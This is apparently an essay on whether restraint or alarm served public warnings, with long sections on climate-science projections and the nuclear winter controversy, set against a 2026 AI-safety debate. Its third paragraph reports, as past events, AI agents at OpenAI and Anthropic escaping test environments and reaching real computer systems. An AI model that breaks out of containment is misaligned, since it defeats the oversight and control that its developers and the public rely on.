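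Leike and Sharma had given warnings similar to Coxon's, but tens of millions fewer people saw them, so his bluntness was not the main reason for the public's reaction. Fortune (2026) argued that Coxon benefited from anger about data centers. There had been almost no opposition to them when Hinton left Google in 2023, but polls found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. Paddo attributed the reaction to the replies, in which people still working at the companies confirmed what Coxon had said. Both explanations are plausible. Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centers was turning, and he got neither the audience nor the public agreement that Coxon did.

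Concern about children had also made some Republicans more willing to listen to warnings about AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* described the congressional testimony of Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Their case does not involve superintelligence, but a politician who distrusts AI companies because of such cases has less reason to dismiss other complaints about them.

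Technical progress probably explains more of the change among insiders and officials. Laboratory employees had petitioned for slower development in July, weeks before Coxon resigned. That summer, within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, Anthropic had also announced that its own models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems. The administration's "mild panic" followed a new model, and Amodei said he changed his mind partly because of how fast the technology had progressed since roughly the summer.

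But a dramatic resignation, with confirmation from senior colleagues, better explains the timing of September's rise in public attention than technical progress does. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week than in the previous year, and AI systems did not improve that much in a week.

Self-policing is the hardest cause to assess because it may have both helped and hurt. Hubinger's agreement mattered because he held a senior job at a leading company, and the community had spent years placing careful people in such jobs. But if Coxon was right that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, restraint had kept useful information from the public. Some observers described the events of September as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a hidden opinion once they see others do so. That would fit Leahy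 and Alfour's 2023 complaint that people who wanted a halt were each waiting for someone respectable to say so.

There may also have been little to hide. Hinton and Musk had given public estimates of 10% to 20% for years, and many researchers may have become frightened only that summer, after the escapes. Anonymous surveys of laboratory staff from 2024 or 2025 could help distinguish the two explanations, because staff who were hiding their fear would probably have admitted it there.

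## Did restraint help climate science or make its warnings too mild?

Climate scientists have argued for decades about how alarming their warnings should be. They have published numerical projections since the 1970s, and researchers have checked many of them against later measurements.

### The least-drama hypothesis

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposed that climate scientists lean toward the milder conclusion when evidence is uncertain, a tendency it called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, skepticism and a cool head, so a conclusion that would provoke strong emotion makes them uneasy. They then demand more evidence for it than for a dull one, often without noticing.

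Statistical habits also lead researchers to understate danger. Researchers usually claim an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. When the possible effect is a danger, this rule guards against false alarms but makes researchers more likely to miss a real threat.

Only a cause that pushed in one direction would explain the pattern the team thought it had found. An ordinary fear of being wrong should make people equally wary of guessing too high and too low, and a wish to stay close to one's colleagues should leave errors on both sides of the truth, so neither would explain it.

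Its evidence came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. By 2009 Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk well below the panel's worst case. The panel had also left out the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds about 1,672 billion tons of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere.

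The IPCC's first report, in 1990, is a counterexample to the view that the panel's warnings were too mild. It projected more warming than followed, and sea level rose less than its middle estimate. The panel's later claims about hurricanes were close to those of other experts. Brysse and colleagues reported these findings. They also reported that two of the reviews they relied on used much of the same data, so their sources are less independent than they appear.

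The team used an example from geology to show that scientists avoid drama even without political pressure. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs because they found it too sensational, though no industry was lobbying them. But caution looks foolish in this example because the dramatic idea won, and geologists have also rejected plenty of dramatic ideas that were wrong.

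The team illustrated the penalties with a false alarm about ozone. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had found high levels of a chlorine compound there. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared that year, though one comparable to some Antarctic holes did open in 2011. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The team knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists in the same way for sounding too calm.

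Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that scientists' best guesses about some climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". This is the team's most direct testimony that scientists softened a published assessment, but it is one man's account of what others privately thought. In 2026, Coxon made a similar claim about AI executives.

### James Hansen and the West Antarctic ice sheet

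James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told the US Senate in 1988 that human-caused warming had begun. Almost two decades later, a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen recalled in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that he couldn't think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with ice experts.

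Hansen blamed "scientific reticence" and thought it helped scientists' careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen remembered that people considered the scientists who called Mercer alarmist more authoritative, and that those who preached caution did better at winning grants. The Department of Energy had withdrawn funding from his group after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. He admitted he couldn't prove reticence was the cause.

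He also recalled a conference in the late 1980s where participants told a journalist that, in a secret ballot, most of them would say greenhouse warming was probably under way. But it bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves".

The ice sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 meters over centuries to millennia. When the IPCC's authors were writing their 2007 report, new observations showed parts of it changing much faster than their models could explain. They added up the contributions to sea level rise that they could calculate well, assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100, stating what they had left out. They could instead have used the models with warnings, combined several rough estimates, or published a figure as a probable lower bound. Richard Alley,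 one of the lead authors, said that they "dug [their] heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer.

Hansen objected that people would read the range as a prediction of the total rise, and journalists did write about "reduced" estimates. Individual scientists soon published figures as high as two meters.

Hansen then gave his own example, in which the ice sheets add 1 centimeter to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and the amount doubles every decade. The ninth decade alone adds 256 centimeters, bringing the total to about 5 meters by 2095. He said he couldn't prove that the doubling time was right, but that it was a far better guess than a straight line.

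Three quarters of that rise would come after 2075, so nobody can check the total yet, but the doubling should already be visible. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Global Warming Acceleration and Recovery*, wrote that the rate of ice melt had not increased in the past decade, though they expected it to increase soon. Their subject was meltwater in the North Atlantic, which has more to do with Greenland than Antarctica, but the lack of an increase still counts against a doubling every ten years. The IPCC probably gave readers too little idea of how bad the rise could be, and Hansen's alternative looks too steep so far.

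### Missing knowledge or social pressure?

A projection can be too mild because scientists didn't know about some process, or because they knew about it and shied away from it. Only the second kind of error supports the least-drama hypothesis.

The IPCC's 1996 report contains a clear case of the first kind. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the panel projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimeters in 30 years, and it rose by 9. The panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so it must have overestimated something else. At the time, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilize Antarctic ice from below, so being bolder wouldn't have helped them.

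By 2007 the IPCC's authors knew that their figure left out some ice loss. Several later said that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had, and the newer methods of estimating ice loss had not yet passed peer review. That explains why they gave no central estimate for the missing part, but not why they didn't call their figure a lower bound, which would have required no new physics. If the IPCC erred on the side of least drama anywhere in its work, it was probably in choices like that one.

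If scientists routinely understated their results, their projections of global temperature should also tend to be too low. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with later measurements. Ten matched the measurements, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. To remove this error, the team divided the warming by the change in forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that gases and particles cause, in watts per square meter. They then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get the warming that each model and the real climate would show as carbon dioxide doubled. On that measure, 14 of the 17 matched.

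The correction also explains the most famous overestimates. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 projected about 54% too much warming, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The IPCC's 1990 projection assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did. These overestimates came mostly from mistakes about human behavior, so they are weak evidence against the idea that scientists err on the side of least drama.

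The test is fairly lenient. A projection passes if its difference from the measurements could plausibly be zero, so vague projections pass more easily. One of the four researchers also worked at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's models. But the researchers published their code, and leniency wouldn't cause the failed projections to include both overestimates and underestimates.

Reviewers at the fact-checking site Science Feedback reached a similar conclusion about a 2019 *New York Times* essay headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". In *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that the world had warmed about as fast as scientists projected. Berg agreed that polar ice had melted faster than early forecasts, and said limited knowledge had made those forecasts very cautious. But limited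 knowledge doesn't have to make a forecast cautious, because scientists could instead give a wider range of outcomes. Another reviewer, Lauren Simkins, said the IPCC does not underestimate intentionally. She may well be right, but Brysse and colleagues never said that it did.

The IPCC has since moved in that direction by adding a dashed curve alongside its main sea-level projections for unlikely but severe ice-sheet processes that it can't rule out. Not all of the more recent errors have made projections too mild. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that regional projections agreed with measurements across 96% of the ocean's area and tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water.

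The least-drama hypothesis therefore fails as a general account of climate science. A narrower version, about how committees handle extreme outcomes they can't calculate, is still plausible.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Opponents of climate policy accused scientists of exaggerating. As evidence, they often quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who also took part in the nuclear winter dispute, as saying that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts we might have".

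He did say those words, but Brysse and colleagues printed the whole passage, which begins with scientists' ethical duty to tell the whole truth, including every caveat. He then said that scientists are also people who want to reduce the risk of disaster, and that this requires media coverage, which is easier to get with dramatic claims. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both."

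The short version of Schneider's quotation makes him appear to advise giving in to a temptation he was only describing. A critic could still fairly object to the full version, since most people don't think of honesty as something to balance against effectiveness. Schneider was describing a problem that most public scientists have but few discuss, and opponents quoted his candid remarks for decades. AI safety groups that debate their tone on public forums also risk giving opponents quotations to use against them.

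### The 2009 emails

Scientists have also tried to keep out people who thought the danger was exaggerated. In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one from 2004, the unit's director, Phil Jones, told the American climate scientist Michael Mann that he didn't want two papers in the next IPCC report. "Kevin and I will keep them out somehow," he wrote, even if they had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. In another email, Mann suggested that colleagues stop submitting work to *Climate Research*, a journal that had published a paper by two skeptics.

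The IPCC report cited both papers anyway. The journal's incoming chief editor and several colleagues had resigned over the skeptics' paper because they thought it should not have passed review, so Mann's low opinion of the journal was not just hostility to outsiders.

An inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded in 2010 that the unit's scientists were honest and rigorous and had not undermined the IPCC's conclusions. It criticized them for repeatedly failing to be open, particularly in responding to requests for information. A parliamentary committee and a panel of outside scientists also found no dishonesty in the research.

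Jones's email looks like the expulsion of rivals that Gieryn described in Edinburgh, except that here the attempt failed. A scientist who thinks a paper is bad should argue against including it. The damage came from planning in private to exclude it, because readers of the email had reason to wonder which other papers were missing.

### Climate "doomism"

Mann later became the best-known critic of what he calls doomism, the claim that catastrophe is so certain or so close that action is pointless. But he also called the IPCC "overly conservative" in many respects, in a 2013 article reposted in thinc.blog's *Mike Mann* (2013).

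In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the famine, lethal heat and economic collapse that severe warming might cause. Mann objected that the article exaggerated the near-term threat from methane in permafrost and wrongly said satellite data showed warming twice as fast as scientists had thought. He also argued that a message of doom could paralyze readers. Other writers defended the article because the public had heard so little about the worst outcomes. Wallace-Wells had said he was describing a future without aggressive action.

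Mann's factual corrections were sound, and they would have been just as necessary if the errors had been reassuring. Experiments can test his worry about paralysis better than climatologists can, because it is a claim about psychology. In 2022 Wallace-Wells wrote that the world seemed to be heading for two to three degrees of warming and that the most frightening outcomes had become much less likely. He credited much of that to cheaper clean energy and stronger policy, so his revised outlook doesn't settle who was right in 2017.

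### Has warming sped up?

Mann's dispute with Hansen is easier to judge, because new measurements arrive every year. *Is climate change speeding up?* (Mooney and Osaka, 2023) reported that Hansen and his colleagues expected the pace of warming to increase by 50% in the coming decades. Mann, who wrote that "the truth is bad enough," argued that no acceleration was visible yet.

Hansen went further in early 2025, saying that warming had been twice as fast since 2010. In Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025), Mann cited a recent study that found no evidence of acceleration. Hansen answered that "the real world is the judge, and so far she is on our side."

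The study Mann cited could easily have missed a real acceleration. In *The great acceleration debate*, Hausfather (2025) pointed out that the study's method would have detected a change after 2010 only if warming had sped up by about 85%, more than scientists expected. He thought the acceleration was real, because the oceans were gaining heat faster and the air contained less sunlight-reflecting pollution.

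*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) subtracted the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, from five temperature records. All five then showed an acceleration with more than 98% confidence. Without the adjustment, confidence was below 95%. The paper also remarked that Hansen had not discussed statistical significance in his 2025 paper. RealClimate (2026), a site run by climate scientists, described the result as "some evidence for acceleration" and asked for better prediction methods.

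By October, *How not to detect warming acceleration* (Hausfather, 2026) could include another year of data. Hausfather calculated that the world had warmed by 0.18°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and by 0.35°C per decade since. If warming had been steady, a change that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Once he accounted for El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, that probability fell below 0.1%.

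In the same article, Hausfather criticized two researchers, Jin and Pu, who claimed to have found a significant acceleration in unadjusted data. They had searched for the year that gave the biggest contrast, then tested it as though they had picked it in advance. Hausfather tried a similar procedure on 5,000 simulated records with steady warming, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 22% to 34% of them. He agreed with Jin and Pu that warming had sped up but still told his readers that their test was bad, and outsiders have good reason to trust a community that treats its allies' errors this way.

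As of late 2026, Hansen looks right that warming has accelerated, and Mann was right that the temperature record alone had not yet proved it. They differed more in tone than in numbers. RealClimate (2024) placed Hansen's projected range in the middle of the climate models' results, and Hausfather (2024), in *Factcheck*, found the recent acceleration broadly in line with the IPCC's projections. So faster warming doesn't show that the IPCC was too mild. Hansen's more dramatic forecast is still untested. Inside Climate News' *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration* described it as a possible shutdown of a major ocean current by 2050.

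The apparent slowdown in warming between 1998 and 2012 is an earlier, rough test of least drama. Hausfather thinks climate scientists made too much of it, and Foster and Rahmstorf note that it was never statistically significant. Scientists thus seem to have accepted weak evidence more readily for a reassuring change than for an alarming one. But skeptics were loudly promoting the slowdown, so scientists had to discuss it, and the experience gave them good reason to distrust the next short trend.

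### Predictions with a deadline

Alarming predictions have also been wrong. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 dated predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty.

The failed predictions are embarrassing for the people who made them, but they don't measure climate science's failure rate. The collection includes celebrities and campaigners as well as scientists. The expired predictions in any such collection will also all have failed, because nobody would have published the survey after a global collapse. The count does show how often people gave a confident date for a danger that has no fixed date.

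Some well-known climate deadlines began as milder claims. In 2018 *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". As an essay in Asterisk explains, the IPCC had said that 2030 was roughly the deadline for holding warming to 1.5°C, a target that diplomats had chosen. That target is not a physical threshold at which catastrophe begins.

The same essay accuses scientists themselves of a bias toward drama. Thousands of papers a year use a scenario called RCP8.5, often as business as usual, although it assumes that coal use per person will rise sixfold by 2100. Even a perfect climate model can alarm people unduly if it starts from very unlikely emissions. If this criticism is right, climate science has been too mild about ice loss while exaggerating future coal use, and the two errors don't cancel out for anyone who has to plan for either.

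### What restraint did for trust and policy

Restraint didn't protect climate scientists from attack. Ben Santer was the lead author of the chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report that first attributed warming to human activity. The ozone chemist Neil Harris told Brysse's team that industry "absolutely vilified" Santer, and that this made later authors more careful. Accusations of alarmism still became more frequent after the 2007 report, even though it left out the acceleration of the ice sheets.

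Caution may have worked better on people who weren't already hostile. Even Hansen said the IPCC's extreme care was an asset that made its conclusions authoritative and widely accepted. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no blunter IPCC to compare with the real one. The harm from secrecy is better documented. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the 2009 emails reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

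The effect on policy is even harder to show. The *Asterisk* essay suggests that the 1.5°C target and its short deadline encouraged the Biden administration's spending on clean energy, but its evidence is mostly that the spending came after the target. It also says that fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87%. In its account, most people accept climate science but don't want to pay much to act on it, and fossil fuels are very hard to replace. If so, a frightening sea-level estimate in 2007 would probably have done little to cut emissions. It could have mattered more to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who needed to know that 59 centimeters was not the worst case.

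## What happened to the scientists who warned of nuclear winter?

The IPCC left ice-sheet collapse out of its sea-level figure because it couldn't calculate how fast the collapse might happen. The five scientists who introduced the theory of nuclear winter in 1983 faced uncertainties at least as large, but they published their numbers. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, also presented the results to millions of newspaper readers before the paper appeared in a journal. Sagan was already famous for the television series *Cosmos*, and he lost some respect among scientists for the warning.

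### How burning cities could cool the Earth

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war, mainly because of smoke. A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometers, and burning wood, plastic and oil give off black soot. With enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which one huge column of hot air carries the smoke upward. Sunlight then heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, it can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape to space, so the surface becomes dark and cold, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

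The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks first estimated the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982. According to Brian Martin's essay *Nuclear winter*, the editors of the environmental journal *Ambio* had asked Crutzen to cover the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, whose initials spell TTAPS, then calculated how far temperatures would fall. Their 1983 *Science* paper, *Nuclear winter*, considered many possible wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). It found that daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C.

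The main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war, with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. Levi and Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear winter*, an article for *Physics Today*, explained that the amount of smoke comes from multiplying four numbers:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes smoke × share of the smoke that rain doesn't remove at once

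In the TTAPS team's calculation, the outer parts of cities produced the most smoke. The team assumed that 228,000 square kilometers of them would burn, with 1.5 grams of fuel burning on each square centimeter. If 4.5% of that fuel became smoke and rain removed 25% of the smoke, about 115 million metric tons would remain. City centers and forests brought the total to about 210 million.

Nobody knew any of the four numbers well, and multiplying them compounded the errors. Levi and Rothman thought the total could plausibly be anywhere from 4 million to 318 million tons of smoke. The share of overhead sunlight that gets past absorbing smoke is e^(−τ), where the optical depth τ is proportional to the amount of smoke. The TTAPS total gave a τ of 1.6, which would let through about 20% of the light. If the smoke spread in the same way, 4 million tons would let through 97% and 318 million about 9%.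 Scattering and a lower sun would dim the light further, but the gap would remain. Two competent scientists could therefore use the same formula and disagree about whether the war would noticeably change the weather.

The temperature model was also crude. It simulated a single column of air on a planet without oceans, with smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere from the start. In the model, land temperatures fell by about 30°C within 20 days. The team estimated that oceans would make the drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

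### Publicity before publication

The TTAPS team sought criticism before going public. Almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983 to examine the findings, and a group of 40 biologists considered the effects on living things. *Science* had accepted the paper by the time the campaign began. But Sagan's article came out on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. A public conference in Washington opened the next day, and the *Science* paper didn't appear until 23 December.

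The campaign was large. Sagan worked with a public relations firm and prepared presentations for a college tour, according to Knoblauch (2014). He also reached tens of millions of people in one evening by joining a televised discussion that followed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war.

Critics objected, as Reason's skeptical *Nuclear Winter* (1985) did, that the public read about the findings in the Sunday paper nearly eight weeks before the scientific paper came out. An invited review may well be more thorough than one by the usual two or three journal referees, but during those weeks, scientists who hadn't been invited had no published paper to check the newspaper account against.

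The *Parade* article was also more confident than the evidence allowed. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, told readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinized the results and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. He admitted that the team might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder, but added that, judging by experience, further harms were likely. He exempted narrow strips of coastline from the deepest cold but never mentioned that the model had no oceans.

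His most striking claim was that a "mere 100 megatons" exploded over cities could bring cold and dark almost as severe as in the 5,000-megaton war. Levi and Rothman found that this depended on unusual assumptions. The bombs had to fall only on city centers, where there is most to burn, and the team had at least doubled several of the numbers from its main scenario. Together these changes raised the smoke from city centers nearly tenfold. Levi and Rothman calculated that such an attack, though small in megatons, would burn about a tenth of the area of roughly 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

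Sagan (1983) drew policy conclusions from the result in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a longer essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which many officials read. He proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could set off the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, and he called it "apparently inescapable" that both should cut their arsenals below the threshold. He also argued that a first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker.

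This essay was much more open about the model's limits, and said that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%. But the threshold was a weak basis for a treaty. By Sagan's own figures, a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, while it might take 2,000 to 3,000 at missile silos. The number of warheads therefore matters less than where they land. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review by Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, pointed out that a country forced to give up most of its weapons might well keep the ones aimed at cities.

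Sagan seems to have held two views about how much evidence a frightening claim needs. He opened the *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others. In *Parade* he wrote that scientific conservatism was of doubtful use when billions of lives were at stake. Both views are reasonable, since a false alarm about the end of civilization does damage and failing to warn of a real threat does far more. A scientist could satisfy both by warning early and giving the full range of results, but Sagan gave *Parade*'s readers mostly the severe ones.

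Sagan had a practical reason to use his fame. Three of his co-authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was afraid of antagonizing the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes how Pollack asked Sagan for help and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections. Without a celebrity on the team, the paper might have come out later or in a weaker form. But the public came to see nuclear winter as Sagan's personal theory, although he had contributed relatively little of the science, and people could dismiss it because they disliked him.

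### From winter to autumn

Other researchers soon built models with winds, oceans and rain. In 1984 Curt Covey and two colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found a drop of 10 to 20°C, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*. In its 1985 report, a National Research Council committee used a central estimate of 180 million tons of smoke, close to the TTAPS figure, with a range of 20 million to 650 million. The committee considered severe cooling a real possibility that nobody could yet confirm.

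In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who later described the "double ethical bind", published a reappraisal of nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model showed milder and patchier cooling, because rain removed much of the smoke and the oceans supplied heat. They assigned the theory's most apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". People began to call the milder scenario nuclear autumn.

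The new name made the danger sound smaller than it was. Sagan had noted that cooling of just 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would wipe out wheat and corn in the United States. Thompson and Schneider still expected serious harm to agriculture, so their work gave good reason to stop talking about extinction but much less reason to stop worrying about famine.

In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and their TTAPS colleagues wrote that they had offered their 1983 temperatures as "first-order estimates", meaning rough initial ones. That is a fair account of the *Science* paper, which described its results as imprecise, but few readers of *Parade* could have guessed that the estimates were rough.

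The correction came mostly from scientists who took the danger seriously. Over eight years, more than 25 researchers in four countries carried out eleven full studies, many funded by the US government. Sagan's campaign probably helped secure that funding, though Congress had already held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's work in 1982.

### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effects to those of Tambora's 1815 eruption, which led to a "year without a summer". Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, and crews didn't cap the last one until November. The sky near the fires went black at noon, and temperatures around the Persian Gulf fell by several degrees. But little of the smoke reached the stratosphere,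 and it didn't disrupt Asia's harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The Kuwait oil fires are weak evidence against nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate oil fires are quite different from a burning city. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires rose far into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it, as the theory requires. But Sagan himself had used the oil fires as an example on national television, and within months even people who couldn't follow an argument about soot could see that he had been wrong.

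### Research since 2007

By 1994 research on nuclear winter had almost stopped. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that exploding little more than one megaton over cities could cool the world by 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by 10%. Using modern models, they also found that the amount of smoke a large American-Soviet war might produce would cool the world by 7 to 8°C. Both temperature figures are averages over land and sea, so they can't be compared directly with the 1983 figures for land alone.

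The sharpest challenge came in 2018 from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Its researchers reused an India-Pakistan war scenario and a climate model from earlier work by Toon and Robock's group, which had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The Los Alamos team found only small effects after the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation. The teams disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, which depends on how much there is to burn and whether a firestorm forms. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that Los Alamos had modeled a fire unlike those in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city.

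Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observed that university scientists usually find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. But in 2020 Lawrence Livermore found a stronger effect than Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, had found, though it was shorter than the university group's. The university side also has funders with a point of view, including Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy.

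Congress asked the National Academies to settle what it could. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies. It did no modeling of its own, but recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. The National Academies disclosed that the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories had funded the study. Ross found the report comprehensive but cautious, and noted that it mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. Forty-two years after TTAPS, scientists still disagreed about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, though they largely agreed that a lot of smoke there would cool the planet substantially.

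The United Nations has also set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, its first study of the subject since 1988. UNA-UK, a group that supports the United Nations, reported that 144 countries voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The members include Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. His presence should make it harder for governments to dismiss the findings as disarmament campaigning. The panel consulted outside groups in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva that September. It had not reported as of December 2026, and UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists the report for 2027.

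### Who kept quiet?

Some skeptics were reluctant to attack a theory that might prevent a war. Russell Seitz, one of its most persistent critics, reported in 1986 that the physicist Freeman Dyson had called the TTAPS paper an "absolutely atrocious piece of science". Dyson despaired of correcting the public record and asked who would want to be accused of favoring nuclear war. He later wrote that he wanted to tear the theory apart as a scientist but to believe it as a human being.

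Dyson was one of the most secure scientists in America. If he felt this pressure, younger people with doubts probably felt it more, though nobody knows how many stayed silent. Sagan had thanked him among some 30 people who discussed or reviewed a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Another was George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who later called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" in his memory, according to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) on Seitz's blog, VVattsUpWithThat. Sagan made clear that the people he thanked weren't responsible for his conclusions, but readers who saw so many eminent names would hardly have guessed how strongly some of them might object.

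Some scientists publicly criticized the nuclear winter research. The editor of *Nature* wrote in March 1984 that nuclear winter was "not yet established", and in 1986 the journal published a complaint by the climatologist Kerry Emanuel that work on the subject lacked scientific integrity. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller said the uncertainties were too great to know whether a war would cool the climate, though he didn't deny that it might. He was also promoting Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which would be much less useful if even a small nuclear war could ruin the climate.

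Sagan's side also had reasons to stay silent, as the fears of NASA's director show. The best-known penalty came in 1992, when members of the National Academy of Sciences challenged Sagan's nomination and he failed to win the votes he needed. His work on nuclear winter, which many people have blamed, may have contributed, particularly so soon after the Kuwait oil fires, but the ballot was secret and other explanations are at least as plausible. Some members thought his research too thin for election, and the biologist Lynn Margulis, his former wife, blamed jealousy. Harvard had denied him tenure in 1968, long before his work on nuclear winter, when some colleagues already distrusted his taste for publicity.

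The careers of Sagan's colleagues also suggest that the theory wasn't the main thing held against him. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, and Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone. The Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal in 1994 for reaching the public, two years after declining to admit him as a scientist.

### Did the warning change nuclear policy?

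Officials took the warning seriously at first. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Defense Department to report on the subject. But most people found that nuclear winter supported what they already believed. The department concluded in 1985 that the possibility only strengthened the case for deterrence. Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for his missile shield, and the Soviet government used it to argue against American plans for limited nuclear war. Sagan, who had opposed the arms race for years, used it to call for disarmament.

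The best evidence that the scientists had influence comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. According to *Smithsonian*, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. In a 2000 interview, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory made him more concerned about the arms race.

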